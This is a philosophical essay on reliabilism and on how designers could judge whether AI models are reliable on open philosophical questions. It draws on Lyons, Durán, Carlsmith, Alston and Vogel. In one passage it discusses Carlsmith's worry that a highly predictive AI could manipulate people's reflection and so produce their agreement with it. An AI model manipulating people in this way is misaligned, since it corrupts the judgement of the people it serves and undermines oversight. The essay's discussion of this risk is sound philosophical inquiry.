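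Another remedy is to split a type wherever its success rate varies. James Beebe proposed, roughly, that among beliefs formed by the same procedure, the relevant type is the broadest one that we can't divide into groups with different success rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection from Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson that such types may make reliability equivalent to truth. In the example, we could divide the open questions into the 200 that the model gets right and the 300 that it gets wrong, with success rates of 100% and 0%. If we allow that division, the model's beliefs are justified exactly when they are true, and we can't measure its reliability without an answer key.

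### Typing by algorithm and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, takes his process types from cognitive psychology, so that philosophers can't choose them to suit the verdicts they want. Psychologists distinguish mental processes by their algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that turn inputs into outputs. You can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition, or by the digit-by-digit method that children learn at school. These are three different processes, though they all give the same answer.

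Algorithms alone are too coarse to define types of process, because a person may follow the same procedure drunk or sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood and the contrast of an image on the retina. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if they come from the same algorithm with the same parameter values. In Smith's case the type is something like visual recognition of natural objects at a certain contrast, image size and level of attention. The window is irrelevant unless it distorts what she sees.

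A change of subject matter doesn't by itself make a new process. On Lyons's test, you use one algorithm to recognise both dogs and cats if no injury could take away one ability without the other. It also doesn't matter whether an algorithm happens to succeed in a particular case. Someone who "multiplies" by adding will get 2 × 2 right and 3 × 3 wrong, and Lyons thinks that both beliefs are equally unjustified, which seems correct. He also accepts the less comfortable consequence that if a generally good birdwatcher consistently misidentifies one species, their beliefs about that species are as justified as the rest, provided that the algorithm and parameters are the same.

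Lyons's theory is about human minds, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a language model. The model uses the same trained network for every question, which suggests a single algorithm and therefore 95.1 per cent reliability on population ethics. But parts of the network might specialise. Lyons's test would be whether we could disable the model's ability to do population ethics while leaving its arithmetic intact. The two might also differ in what Lyons calls parameters. He counts similarity to a stored template as a parameter in human recognition, so similarity to the training data might be one in a model, and open questions might tend to score low on it.

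These questions have to be answered by experiment, and one merit of Lyons's theory is that neither the model's builder nor its critics can settle them by choosing a convenient description. But even if experiments showed that the model uses one algorithm throughout, the designer would still have no reason to trust it on population ethics, just as anyone who asks the birdwatcher about the troublesome species would want the record on that species. Lyons's theory may be right about justification and still not tell the designer how reliable the model is on population ethics.

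### Reliable over which inputs

Another way to deal with such cases is to leave the process type broad and restrict the cases over which we measure its reliability. The argument for this begins with people who believe an AI system's outputs without seeing its inputs or knowing much about how it works. They form each belief in the same way, so on Lyons's theory and most of its rivals, all these beliefs come from one process type. Yet if we count every possible input, almost any image classifier is unreliable, because many possible inputs are meaningless static and most classifiers have no way to indicate that an image shows nothing.

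Image classifiers also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested one on vehicles that it recognised perfectly in ordinary positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it mistook a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute, an overturned school bus for a snowplough and an overturned fire engine for a bobsleigh. It misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses.

But people surely can get justified beliefs from such a system when it classifies a picture of an ordinary bus on an ordinary road. If so, their justification doesn't depend on its reliability over all possible inputs. On this approach, we should measure reliability over cases that resemble the present one in both input and output. If the system labels a picture as a hammer, we should look at similar pictures that it also labels as hammers, and at similar pictures of hammers that it misses. The output matters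 because image classifiers have been good at recognising hammers and teapots but bad at recognising screens and printers. The input matters because accuracy can vary greatly among people as well as objects. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that software for classifying faces by gender was about 99 per cent accurate for white men, but only 65.3 per cent accurate in the worst case. A user might then be justified in believing its classification of one face but not another.

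If we could choose the range of questions to fit a process's successes, we could make any process look reliable. For example, adding two numbers is a perfectly reliable way to multiply them if the only question is 2 × 2. So the range has to be reasonably large, and we have to choose it without looking at where the system succeeds. The system's success within the range also mustn't be due to luck. Training on similar cases is the usual reason to think it isn't.

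This approach comes closer to what the designer wants. It leaves out the arithmetic questions and measures the model on questions like the one about the two populations. If we can say which questions are like that one, the figure might be nearer 40 per cent than 95.1.

### When two philosophical questions are alike

Computer scientists can calculate how similar two loan applicants are by taking the differences between them in age, income and so on, dividing each difference by how much that variable typically varies, and adding up the results. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for philosophical questions. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adopts the philosopher William Alston's definition of a reliable instrument as one that would usually give favourable results over "an appropriate range of cases". In philosophy, people could easily disagree about which range is appropriate.

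Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions require the same kind of judgement. Suppose one population contains 10 million people, each with a welfare of 100, and another contains 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. The second has the greater total welfare, by 10 billion to 1 billion. Which population is better is an open question, although it differs from the question about totals by only a few words. Whether a million years of faint contentment would be better for you than eighty splendid years is a question that doesn't mention populations, but it requires much the same judgement as asking which population is better, about whether enough of a small good can outweigh a great one.

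Perhaps two questions are similar when the same mistakes would lead a reasoner astray on both. But philosophers disagree about what the mistakes are. Someone who thinks that the enormous population is better may say that the rest of us go wrong because we can't imagine large numbers. They would want to test a machine on other questions involving large numbers, many of which can be checked. Someone who thinks that the enormous population is worse may say that the mistake is to treat welfare as something we can add up across people, and would see little point in that test. So we already need some view about how to answer the population question in order to choose the range of similar questions, which brings back part of Chisholm's circle. Experimenters can measure whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another, but only if they can mark the answers to both.

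### Truths that could not be false

Even with an agreed range of questions, reliability is odd to measure in philosophy, because many philosophical claims are necessarily true if they are true at all. Conee and Feldman point out that any process type whose only output is a necessary truth must be perfectly reliable, however foolish the thinking behind it. A machine that answered every question with "2 + 2 = 4" would therefore be perfectly reliable. So would a machine that output only the claim that one ought to take just the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, if that claim is a necessary truth.

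Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, give the example of Sam, whose damaged calculator labels every number prime. Sam happens to enter 131,071, which is prime, and believes the result. He seems to have been lucky, but we can't explain this by saying that his belief might easily have been false, because 131,071 is necessarily prime.

Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard suggest looking at the other beliefs the same method could have produced. In Pritchard's example, someone tosses a coin and comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4, but might just as easily have come to believe that it is 5. We can apply the suggestion to Sam. There are 12,251 primes among the whole numbers up to 131,071, so a calculator that calls all of those numbers prime is right about 9 per cent of the time. If we leave out even numbers and multiples of five, it is right about 23 per cent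 of the time. The figure again depends on the range, though the calculator would do badly on any sensible one.

Roland and Cogburn reply with a case in which a benevolent demon makes the broken calculator show only correct answers. Sam's method would now never give him a wrong answer to any question a calculator can answer, so by the revised test he knows that 131,071 is prime, which they take to be the wrong result. This may well be a problem for a theory of knowledge, but a designer would gladly use the calculator for as long as the demon kept helping, and would mostly want to know how long that would be.

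The designer can still learn from Williamson and Pritchard that a test must give the machine a chance to be wrong. For example, the designer can ask it about each claim and, separately, about its denial. A machine that agrees with every statement it is given will then be right exactly half the time, whichever of the claims are true.

### Questions without answers and arguments without verdicts

Some philosophical questions may have no true answer. For example, there may be no fact about whether a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a computer's grid that copies itself, is alive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives this example in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He adds that if there is no such fact, we may have less reason to care how we classify the automaton.

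A model's measured reliability depends on how we treat questions that have no true answer. Of the 500 open questions in the example, the model answered 200 correctly. Suppose that another 200 have no true answer and that it got the remaining 100 wrong. The model is right about 200 of 300 questions (67 per cent) if we leave out those with no true answer, but 200 of 500 (40 per cent) if we count its confident replies to them as errors. To leave them out, we would have to know which they are, and whether ethical questions, for example, have true answers is itself an open philosophical question.

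Perhaps we should judge a machine by its arguments instead of its verdicts. We can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a word has changed its meaning halfway through, and whether the machine has dealt with the obvious objections. A machine that fails these checks is probably not a good philosopher, so they are useful for eliminating candidates, but they are less useful for choosing among the rest. One reasoner may argue that total welfare is all that matters, so the enormous population is better. Another may argue that the enormous population isn't better, so total welfare can't be all that matters. Both arguments are valid, but at least one has a false premise.

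A good argument is also different from a good way of arriving at beliefs. Lyons imagines a person who tests arguments by trying for a few tenths of a second to think of a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If none comes to mind, the person accepts the conclusion. This method may work very well and still occasionally let through a fallacy, such as inferring that it has rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. Lyons holds that the person's fallacious conclusion is then as justified as their valid ones, because the same process produced both. Conversely, a machine might print a flawless proof of a conclusion that it reached by a much less reliable process. By checking the proof, we would learn that the conclusion follows, but very little about whether the machine's next answers will be right.

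Conee and Feldman would doubt that much of reliabilism is left if we judge by argument, since talking about the process would then be an indirect way of talking about the argument. They point out that if we classify reasoning by its patterns of inference, we get the familiar view that a belief is justified if someone infers it in a truth-preserving way from other justified beliefs.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

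Carlsmith offers a target that doesn't assume objective answers. He wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. We start with judgements about particular cases, look for principles that fit them, and revise both until they agree well enough, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. AIs will have to do a lot of this, because they will face decisions unlike any that people have made before.

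One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. We might still want an AI to extend them our way, simply because it is ours, even if we can't describe it. If so, teaching ethics to a machine may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics. Carlsmith leaves open whether some or all philosophical questions also have objective answers.

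On this account we could define a machine's reliability as the share of its answers that people would accept after reflecting well. The definition works even for questions that have no answer independent of us. But when a question does have an independent answer, reflection may not lead people to it. A civilisation with badly mistaken moral intuitions might reflect for centuries and endorse a refined version of the same mistakes, and a machine that always predicted its conclusions correctly would count as perfectly reliable.

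People may also reach different conclusions. Carlsmith accepts this, and compares the question of whose version of philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whom we should align it with. He assumes only that the answer is some human or set of humans. An AI might then be 90 per cent reliable when measured against the answers one group would endorse and only 50 per cent reliable when measured against another group's, and both figures would be correct.

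Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to match human judgement on every philosophical question. It can recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone without any subtle philosophy, and people constantly get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He worries more about manipulation. An AI that could predict our reactions far better than we can would often have to decide whether a way of persuading us was manipulative, in situations with no close human precedent. It might not be able to settle this by asking us, because we would give opposite answers depending on how it put the question. The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure reliability by what people would endorse, because an AI that helps them reflect may have partly caused their agreement with it.

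## Why designers still need evidence that the machine is reliable

Suppose designers have agreed which philosophical questions matter to them, and that these questions have true answers. They still have to find a machine that gets the answers right. Reliabilists can say that a machine could do this without a criterion of good philosophy, and so people could build one without a criterion too. In a sense this is true. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did. But brewers could taste the beer and throw away the bad batches. Designers without a criterion also need some way to tell a reliable machine from the unreliable ones they might have built instead.

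### Ten machines that disagree

Suppose someone asks ten candidate reasoners, all fluent and well read, how much an hour of a chicken's pain matters compared with an equally intense hour of human pain. One says it matters just as much, another says it doesn't matter at all, and the other eight each give a different fraction in between.

Suppose the designers collect 200 open questions on which all ten machines differ like this. At most one machine can be right about each question, so at most one can be right more than half the time. If machine 7 is right about 164 questions (82 per cent), the other nine have at most 36 right answers among them, an average of 2 per cent each. All ten could also do badly.

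If machine 7 is reliable and has no defeater, reliabilists will say that its beliefs are justified. They will say the same about any of the other nine machines that meets those conditions. Knowing this gives the designers no reason to choose one machine over another. If they draw lots, they have at best a one-in-ten chance of choosing a reliable one.

When we call a machine a competent philosopher, we may mean that it is reliable, that its beliefs are justified, or that its designers are justified in relying on it. These don't always go together. If the designers draw lots and happen to pick machine 7, which is reliable, its beliefs may be justified, but the designers aren't justified in relying on it. Reliabilists would agree, since drawing lots is an unreliable way to form beliefs about which machine is reliable.

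Conversely, the designers could be justified in relying on beliefs that the machine isn't justified in holding. Suppose they have excellent test results for machine 7 but never show them to it. The long record of disagreement among philosophers may then still be a defeater for the machine's own verdicts. The designers could even be justified in relying on machine 3, which is unreliable, if it passed a very good test by a fluke. And if language models have no beliefs, the question of whether a machine's beliefs are justified doesn't arise, but the designers still have to choose which machine to rely on.

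### Stroud and Fumerton on conditional answers

Barry Stroud and Richard Fumerton made a similar complaint about how externalists answer the sceptic. *Lecture Supplement on Barry Stroud’s “Understanding Human Knowledge In General”* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes Stroud's 1989 version, which imagines Descartes as an externalist. Descartes believed that God guarantees the truth of whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly. An externalist can say that if this theory is true, Descartes knows what he thinks he knows. But Descartes also wants to understand how he knows it, and Stroud argues that he can't until he has some reason to accept his theory rather than another.

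Echeverri (2022), in *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the Conditionality Problem for Externalism*, sets out the reasoning that such a person would need. We can adapt it to the designers:

1. Machine 7 believes that a chicken's pain matters a tenth as much as a human's.
2. If a belief comes from a reliable process and the believer has no defeater, the belief is justified.
3. Machine 7's belief comes from a reliable process, and machine 7 has no defeater.
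4. So machine 7's belief is justified.

Reliabilists argue for premise 2, but their theory doesn't help the designers with premise 3. The designers could write the same argument for each of the other machines by changing the number and the fraction. At most one machine is reliable on these questions, so premise 3 is false in at least nine of the ten arguments.

Replacing reliabilism with another theory of justification may not help, since Echeverri notes that every theory of knowledge has this conditional form. He examines the view that when you see asparagus on a market stall, your seeing it is a reason that guarantees the truth of your belief, and that you can know by reflection that you have this reason. The view seems to provide the missing premise, but Echeverri thinks it answers the skeptic no better than externalists do. Once you consider that a computer might be feeding experiences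 to your disembodied brain, you have to ask whether you really are seeing asparagus.

Fumerton asks for more than a true conditional. Pritchard and Ranalli explain in *On Metaepistemological Scepticism* that he wants "philosophical assurance", which we have once there is no philosophical reason left to ask why we should accept something. He compares philosophers to a child who hears that the sky is blue because of the wavelengths of light, and asks why those wavelengths look blue. The child won't be content to hear that they just do. Fumerton thinks we can have this assurance about our own pains, because a pain is directly before the mind of the person who feels it. He thinks we can't have it about physical objects, because a hallucination could give us the same justification for believing in them.

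Bergmann's argument about the deceiving demon applies to Fumerton too, because Fumerton admits that people can think a fact is directly before their minds when it isn't. Designers shouldn't aim for this kind of assurance anyway, because nobody has it about bridges or medicines, and engineers and doctors manage with ordinary evidence.

Stroud's objection is also less troubling for designers than for Descartes. Stroud says the difficulty arises because a theorist of human knowledge is one of the humans whose knowledge the theory has to explain, and that it does not arise when we study another group and draw conclusions only about them. Designers study machines, so they can check a machine's eyesight with their own eyes without first refuting scepticism about the senses. The machine's philosophy is harder to check because the designers' own philosophical judgement is no better established than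 the machine's. If they choose the machine whose fraction for chickens sounds most sensible, they are relying on their own view about chickens, and designers with other views would choose a different machine.

### Having knowledge and being a good source of it

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, which helps to show what machine 7 might have and its designers lack. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target because of the archer's skill, or because one gust of wind blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. Sosa calls a belief "apt" if it is true because of the believer's competence, and he calls apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" is animal knowledge together with a perspective on it. In one version of his view, this perspective is an apt belief that the original belief is apt. A chicken-sexer who has never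 learned their success rate can have animal knowledge that a chick is male. If they see their scores, they can have reflective knowledge too.

Machine 7 may have a lot of animal knowledge about open questions. To choose it for good reasons, the designers need an apt belief that the machine's beliefs are apt. This is like the second part of reflective knowledge, but about the machine's beliefs instead of their own.

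Hilary Kornblith has objected that reflective knowledge is neither better than animal knowledge nor a different kind of knowledge. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, argues that Sosa can answer both objections. The designers don't need to settle this dispute. Even if machine 7 would gain nothing by reflecting on its own reliability, knowing how reliable it is would help the designers a great deal, because they have to pick it out from the nine other machines.

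Fumerton (2011) raises a worry in *Reflective Knowledge and Intellectual Assurance* that matters more to the designers. He doubts that reflective knowledge is philosophically satisfying if it is only an apt belief about an apt belief, with "apt" meaning the same both times. One team of designers might have an apt belief that machine 7 is reliable, while another team mistakenly believes, with equal confidence, that machine 3 is. Neither team could tell from its confidence alone which of them was right.

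The English philosopher Edward Craig started from the position of people like these designers. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he asked why humans have a concept of knowledge at all, and proposed that it grew out of the need to pick out good informants. If you want to know whether there is a tiger nearby, someone up a tree is better placed to tell you than someone on the ground, but you also have to be able to recognise that they are. For Craig, a good informant is as likely to be right as your purposes require, can communicate with you, and has some property you can detect that goes with being right, such as being up the tree.

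Craig thinks someone can know the truth even if nobody at the time has any reason to believe them. In his account, the concept of knowledge became more objective as people considered what inquirers in other circumstances might want from an informant, so it no longer depends on what any one inquirer can detect. Machine 7 may likewise know how much chickens matter, as reliabilists would say, but it is not yet a good informant for the designers, because the other nine machines share all its easily detectable features, such as fluency and confidence.

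### The designers' belief need only be reliable

An externalist can reasonably reply that the designers' belief that machine 7 is reliable, like any other belief, is justified if a reliable process produced it and the designers have no defeater. They don't also have to prove that the process is reliable, since requiring that would lead back to scepticism. Pritchard and Ranalli explain that an externalist can apply the same standard to the crystal-ball gazer, who, unlike someone who trusts perception, has no reliably formed belief that the source is reliable.

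An everyday example supports this reply. A farmer who wants to hire a chicken-sexer can keep the chicks that each applicant has sorted until the cockerels begin to crow, and then count the mistakes. The farmer doesn't need a theory of justification to do this, and it would be strange to say that the resulting belief about an applicant's reliability is unjustified because the farmer has never shown that counting is reliable. Designers of philosophical machines shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the farmer does.

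So the designers need a reliable test, though they don't need a criterion of good philosophy or a refutation of the sceptic. Suppose one team asks a panel of philosophers to mark essays by the ten machines, and the panel prefers machine 7. Another team measures how well each machine's principles agree with one another and with its judgements about cases, and machine 3 scores highest. Each team can truthfully say that its belief about which machine is best is justified if its test is reliable and the team has no defeater. The teams still have to find out whose test is reliable. This may be progress, since a test might be easier to check than an answer about chickens.

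A test also has to be more discriminating than one might expect. Suppose that exactly one of the ten machines is reliable, and that the panel would pass a reliable machine 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 20 per cent of the time. On average it will pass 0.9 reliable machines and 1.8 unreliable ones (nine times 0.2). A randomly chosen machine that passes therefore has only a one in three chance of being reliable (0.9 ÷ 2.7). To raise this to 90 per cent, the designers would need a panel that passes only about one unreliable machine in ninety. To measure this error rate, they would need machines they already knew to be unreliable on open questions.

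### Why it may not help to aim at reliability

Resolving to use the most reliable test may not help designers choose one. In *Esoteric Reliabilism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2019) remarks that telling people to form beliefs reliably is no more useful than telling them to believe what is true. In practice, people need rules of thumb, such as deferring to recognised experts. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts reliabilism but argues that people who consciously try to be reliable may end up less reliable, because they abandon good rules when they think they can do better.

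The evidence comes mostly from statistical prediction rules, which combine a few facts about a case into a forecast. In nearly a hundred studies comparing such rules with expert judgement, the rules almost always did as well or better. Yet experts given a rule often overrule it. They are sometimes right to do so, since a rule that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema will fail in the week they break a leg. But people see far more of these "broken legs" than there are, and Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes traced this to overconfidence.

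Ahlstrom-Vij's simplest example is a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. Rats that have to guess the next colour always choose green, and are right 75 per cent of the time. People typically guess green about 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. If they can't tell which flashes will be red, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

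Designers might well do the same. If their test favoured a machine whose view of chickens they found absurd, they might decide that this was a special case. Sieck and Arkes reduced overconfidence somewhat by showing people graphs of how well they had judged their own performance and then questioning them about the graphs. But this method requires a record of which judgements were right, which nobody has for open questions.

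Still, the prediction rules earned their reputation in fields where predictions can be checked against outcomes, such as whether borrowers default or former prisoners reoffend. Ahlstrom-Vij observes that someone who never departs from a rule will be exactly as reliable as the rule, so sticking to it is a good policy if the rule is right 75 per cent of the time and a terrible one if it is right 10 per cent of the time. Ahlstrom-Vij's solution is for an enlightened few to understand reliabilism while everyone else treats certain rules as fundamental. The designers would presumably belong to the few, and would have to decide which rules the others should treat as fundamental.

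### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has tried to describe the evidence people need to rely on an algorithm. In *Beyond transparency*, which he circulated in 2025 and published in 2026, he defends a view he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or at least scientifically sound, most of the time. Many philosophers and computer scientists think instead that we have to see how the algorithm produced the output. On Durán's view, we judge a system reliable by "reliability indicators", most of which are facts about how people made, tested and used it. He compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users are competent, and other scientists can judge the users' reports.

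Durán groups the indicators into three types. Indicators of technical performance include accuracy, low error rates, sound handling of data and a history of success with similar methods. Indicators of scientific practice concern whether experts helped design the system and whether it draws on established theories and concepts. Social indicators come from how a research community debates a system's outputs, tries to replicate them and compares them with what it already accepts. He holds that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, even when combined with good scientific practice.

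Durán's main example of technical success without the rest is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photographs showed people without criminal convictions, and the others showed people who were convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. This means that, given a random photograph from each group, it would rate the one from the criminal group as more criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán treats the score as an accuracy of about 95 per cent, which is a different measure.

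To check that the network wasn't just memorising photographs, Wu and Zhang relabelled the faces at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the level of chance. This is good evidence that the network had found some real difference between the two original sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with criminality. Durán objects that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and that the program used no criminology, psychology or other relevant knowledge. He concludes that Wu and Zhang weren't justified in believing anyone to be a criminal on the basis of the program's output, however accurate it was.

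This is surely the right verdict, but it is awkward for a reliabilist. If the program classified 95 per cent of all faces correctly, its outputs would be true most of the time, and by Durán's definition we would be justified in believing them. He could reply that it would do worse on photographs outside its own collection, and he does question whether it would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied one. Its isolation from criminology would then be evidence that it is unreliable. Or he could say that even a reliable system needs a connection to established knowledge, but then reliability isn't enough for justification. The first reply fits the rest of his view better. It treats the indicators as evidence about reliability, which is what our designers want.

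Other philosophers have criticised reliabilism about algorithms more directly. Durán reports Paul Humphreys's objection that a system's errors can be serious even when they are too rare to affect its statistics. A philosophical machine that is right about 199 questions out of 200 could do enormous harm if the one it gets wrong is whether animals feel pain. Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that we justify our trust in instruments and our trust in human experts in different ways, and that trust in deep learning doesn't reduce to either. This gives us some reason to doubt the comparison with microscopes, since nobody understands a large neural network as well as opticians understand a lens.

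Durán admits that he doesn't say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, and that different systems need different indicators. If machine 7 has the lower error rate and machine 3 has the better reputation among philosophers, the designers can't use his theory to choose between them.

### Which indicators philosophy has

Designers can use some technical indicators in philosophy. They can test whether a machine gives the same answer when they reword the question, whether its arguments are valid, and whether it describes other people's views accurately. They can also give it checkable questions about decision theory. But they can't measure its error rate on open questions, which is the indicator they would most like to have.

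Philosophy also doesn't have much of a history of successful methods. Durán says that in engineering, practices that visibly work tend to survive, and disasters change how people build things. Programmers learned from the Therac-25, for example, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software that gave patients radiation overdoses. Philosophers have some acknowledged failures to learn from too. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic led to a contradiction, and Frege accepted the point. Designers could easily reject a machine that reasoned as Frege had. But philosophers agree about failures much more often than about successes, so this history is more useful for ruling machines out than for choosing one.

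Indicators of scientific practice help where a philosophical question depends partly on facts. If a machine says that a chicken's pain doesn't matter because chickens have no nerves that detect injury, a biologist can correct it. On the rest of the question, the trouble is that the relevant literature includes arguments for everything from giving chickens' pain equal weight to giving it none. All ten machines have read that literature, whereas Wu and Zhang's program was cut off from the literature relevant to its task.

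The designers might instead check how often each machine agrees with experts. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors thought best. He takes this to show that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. We can't tell from the mismatch alone whether Watson or the local doctors were wrong, but we could find out by tracking how the patients did. If a machine agrees with philosophers in Oxford but not with philosophers in Paris, the designers have no similar outcomes to check to find out who is right.

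Philosophy perhaps has more debate than any other indicator of reliability. In Durán's favourite case, an AI system called BenevolentAI helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses and harm those with poor immune systems. The researchers largely accepted the warning but continued their work, and further laboratory tests supported them. Philosophers are at least as good at raising objections, and a machine whose arguments have survived years of hostile criticism is probably better than one whose arguments collapsed in a week. But philosophers can't follow their debates with laboratory tests, and views on both sides of most old disputes have survived a great deal of criticism.

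Designers can also misunderstand what a machine is reliable about. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because fewer of them had died in the hospital records, where they had received more intensive care. A doctor who took the rating to mean that asthmatics needed less care would have put them in danger. Similarly, a machine might predict very accurately which conclusions philosophers will find convincing. Its designers could easily mistake this for an ability to reach true conclusions, especially if they had tested it by whether philosophers approved of its answers.

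The designers could probably use indicators like these to eliminate several of the ten machines. One contradicts itself when they reword a question, another gets its biology wrong, and a third commits an obvious fallacy whenever the argument gets long. That might leave four that are consistent, well informed and good at answering objections, but still give four different fractions for the chicken. An easy next step would be to ask the four machines which of them to trust.

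## Testing a reasoner by its own judgements or another machine's

If the designers ask the last four machines which of them to trust, each may well name itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared this kind of test to asking a man whether he is honest. He will say yes whether he is or not. The designers could instead count each machine's correct past answers, but somebody has to decide which answers were correct. For open questions, the most readily available graders are the machine itself and other machines like it.

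### Alston's track record

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you look out of the window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I can check by looking too. I could set up a camera instead, but then I would have to look at the photograph. Even if ecologists could calculate where a goldfinch must be, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before anyone had seen it, they would have to start from observations.

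Suppose we do this for a large sample of perceptual beliefs, record whether each was true, and find that 97 per cent were. We conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't one of our premises, so we haven't simply assumed what we set out to prove. But we accept the entries only because we trust perception. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

Alston argues that the record can still justify the conclusion. Reliabilists hold that you can be justified in believing there is a goldfinch outside without first being justified in thinking that perception is reliable. If they are right, the entries in the record can be justified too, and an ordinary inductive argument passes their justification on to the conclusion. Alston thinks this is true even if you notice the circularity and become uneasy about it.

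The argument won't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person will reject the entries. It also can't provide what Alston calls "full reflective assurance", which requires showing that every premise you relied on is justified. If you try to show this, you soon need the reliability of perception as a premise.

By 1993 Alston was less satisfied with the result. A crystal-ball gazer can also say that if gazing is reliable, its record will show that it is. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston wrote, "This is to offer a stone instead of bread". We wanted to tell the sources we can trust from the ones we can't, and the result doesn't help us do that. The designers have the same problem. If machine 7 and machine 3 both give their own answers high marks, the designers still can't tell which to trust, even if machine 7's marks are justified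 and machine 3's aren't.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel published a story that makes this sort of record-keeping look much worse. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. She proceeds as follows:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Trusting the gauge, she believes that the tank is full.
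3. She puts these two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She repeats this on nine more days, with various readings, and counts ten correct readings out of ten.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, and there is nothing wrong with the deduction in step 3 or the generalisation in step 5. So a simple reliabilist has to say that she is now justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Vogel finds this absurd and blames reliabilism. Roxanne has never looked in the tank, and she would also have counted ten correct readings out of ten if the needle had been stuck at half full. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping.

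Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that this problem arises for any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, not only for reliabilism. Many philosophers think that if a table looks red to you, you are justified in believing that it is red, without needing any reason to think that your colour vision is reliable. Cohen points out that you could then bootstrap as Roxanne does. You note that the table looks red and that it is red, conclude that your colour vision was right this time, and repeat this with other objects until you conclude that your colour vision is reliable. He calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

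Coherentists, who think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, face the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve points out that they allow the same steps and only add that the premises and the conclusion become knowledge at the same moment. Sosa's reflective knowledge, which seemed to be what the designers lacked, is just as easy to get, because Roxanne's procedure gives her a belief about the gauge's reliability that fits well with her other beliefs. We could rule all this out by requiring that you know a source is reliable before you learn anything from it, but that would return us to the problem of the criterion.

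### When circular reasoning is harmless

Bergmann thinks we should accept some circularity. Even a perfect and all-knowing God, he says, would have to use God's own ways of knowing to know that they were reliable. In his view, the important question is whether you have real doubts about the source of your beliefs. If you doubt it enough to suspend judgement about its reliability, your doubt is a defeater for everything you believe on the basis of that source, including the premises of any argument in its favour. If you merely entertain the possibility that it is unreliable, a circular argument can still justify you in trusting it.

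*Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy and Delaplante 2011) disputes Bergmann's account of one of his examples. One juror doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy. Another says she overheard Hank calling himself trustworthy, and the first replies that this settles it. Bergmann would say the reasoning is bad because the first juror was already in doubt. Bondy changes the story so that this juror is trusting, has no doubts, and merely wonders what reasons there are to believe Hank. Hank's opinion of himself still doesn't seem to be a reason. Bondy also finds it puzzling that, on Bergmann's view, a sceptic could gain justified beliefs by becoming less reflective.

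Delaplante, replying with David Alexander, asks us to imagine that Hank is a stranger giving directions. If he said he was bad at directions, we would trust his directions less, so perhaps we should trust them more if he says he is good at giving them. This is correct, but the effect may be tiny. Suppose that half of all strangers are reliable, and that 2 per cent of the reliable ones and 10 per cent of the unreliable ones would admit to being bad at directions. If Hank admits it, the chance that he is reliable falls from 50 per cent to about 17, but if he says he is good at them, it rises only to about 52. Designers might similarly learn more when a machine admits incompetence than when it claims competence, unless its developers had trained it to be modest.

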